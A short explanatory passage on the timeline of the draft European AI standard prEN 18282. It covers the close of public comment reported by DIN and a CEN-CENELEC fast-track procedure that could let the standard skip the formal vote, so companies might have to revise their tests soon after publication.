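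Public comment on the draft closed on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN. The final text may come sooner than usual. Under the temporary procedure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI standard can skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. Comments are then left for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes that route, companies could have to revise their tests soon after the standard comes out.
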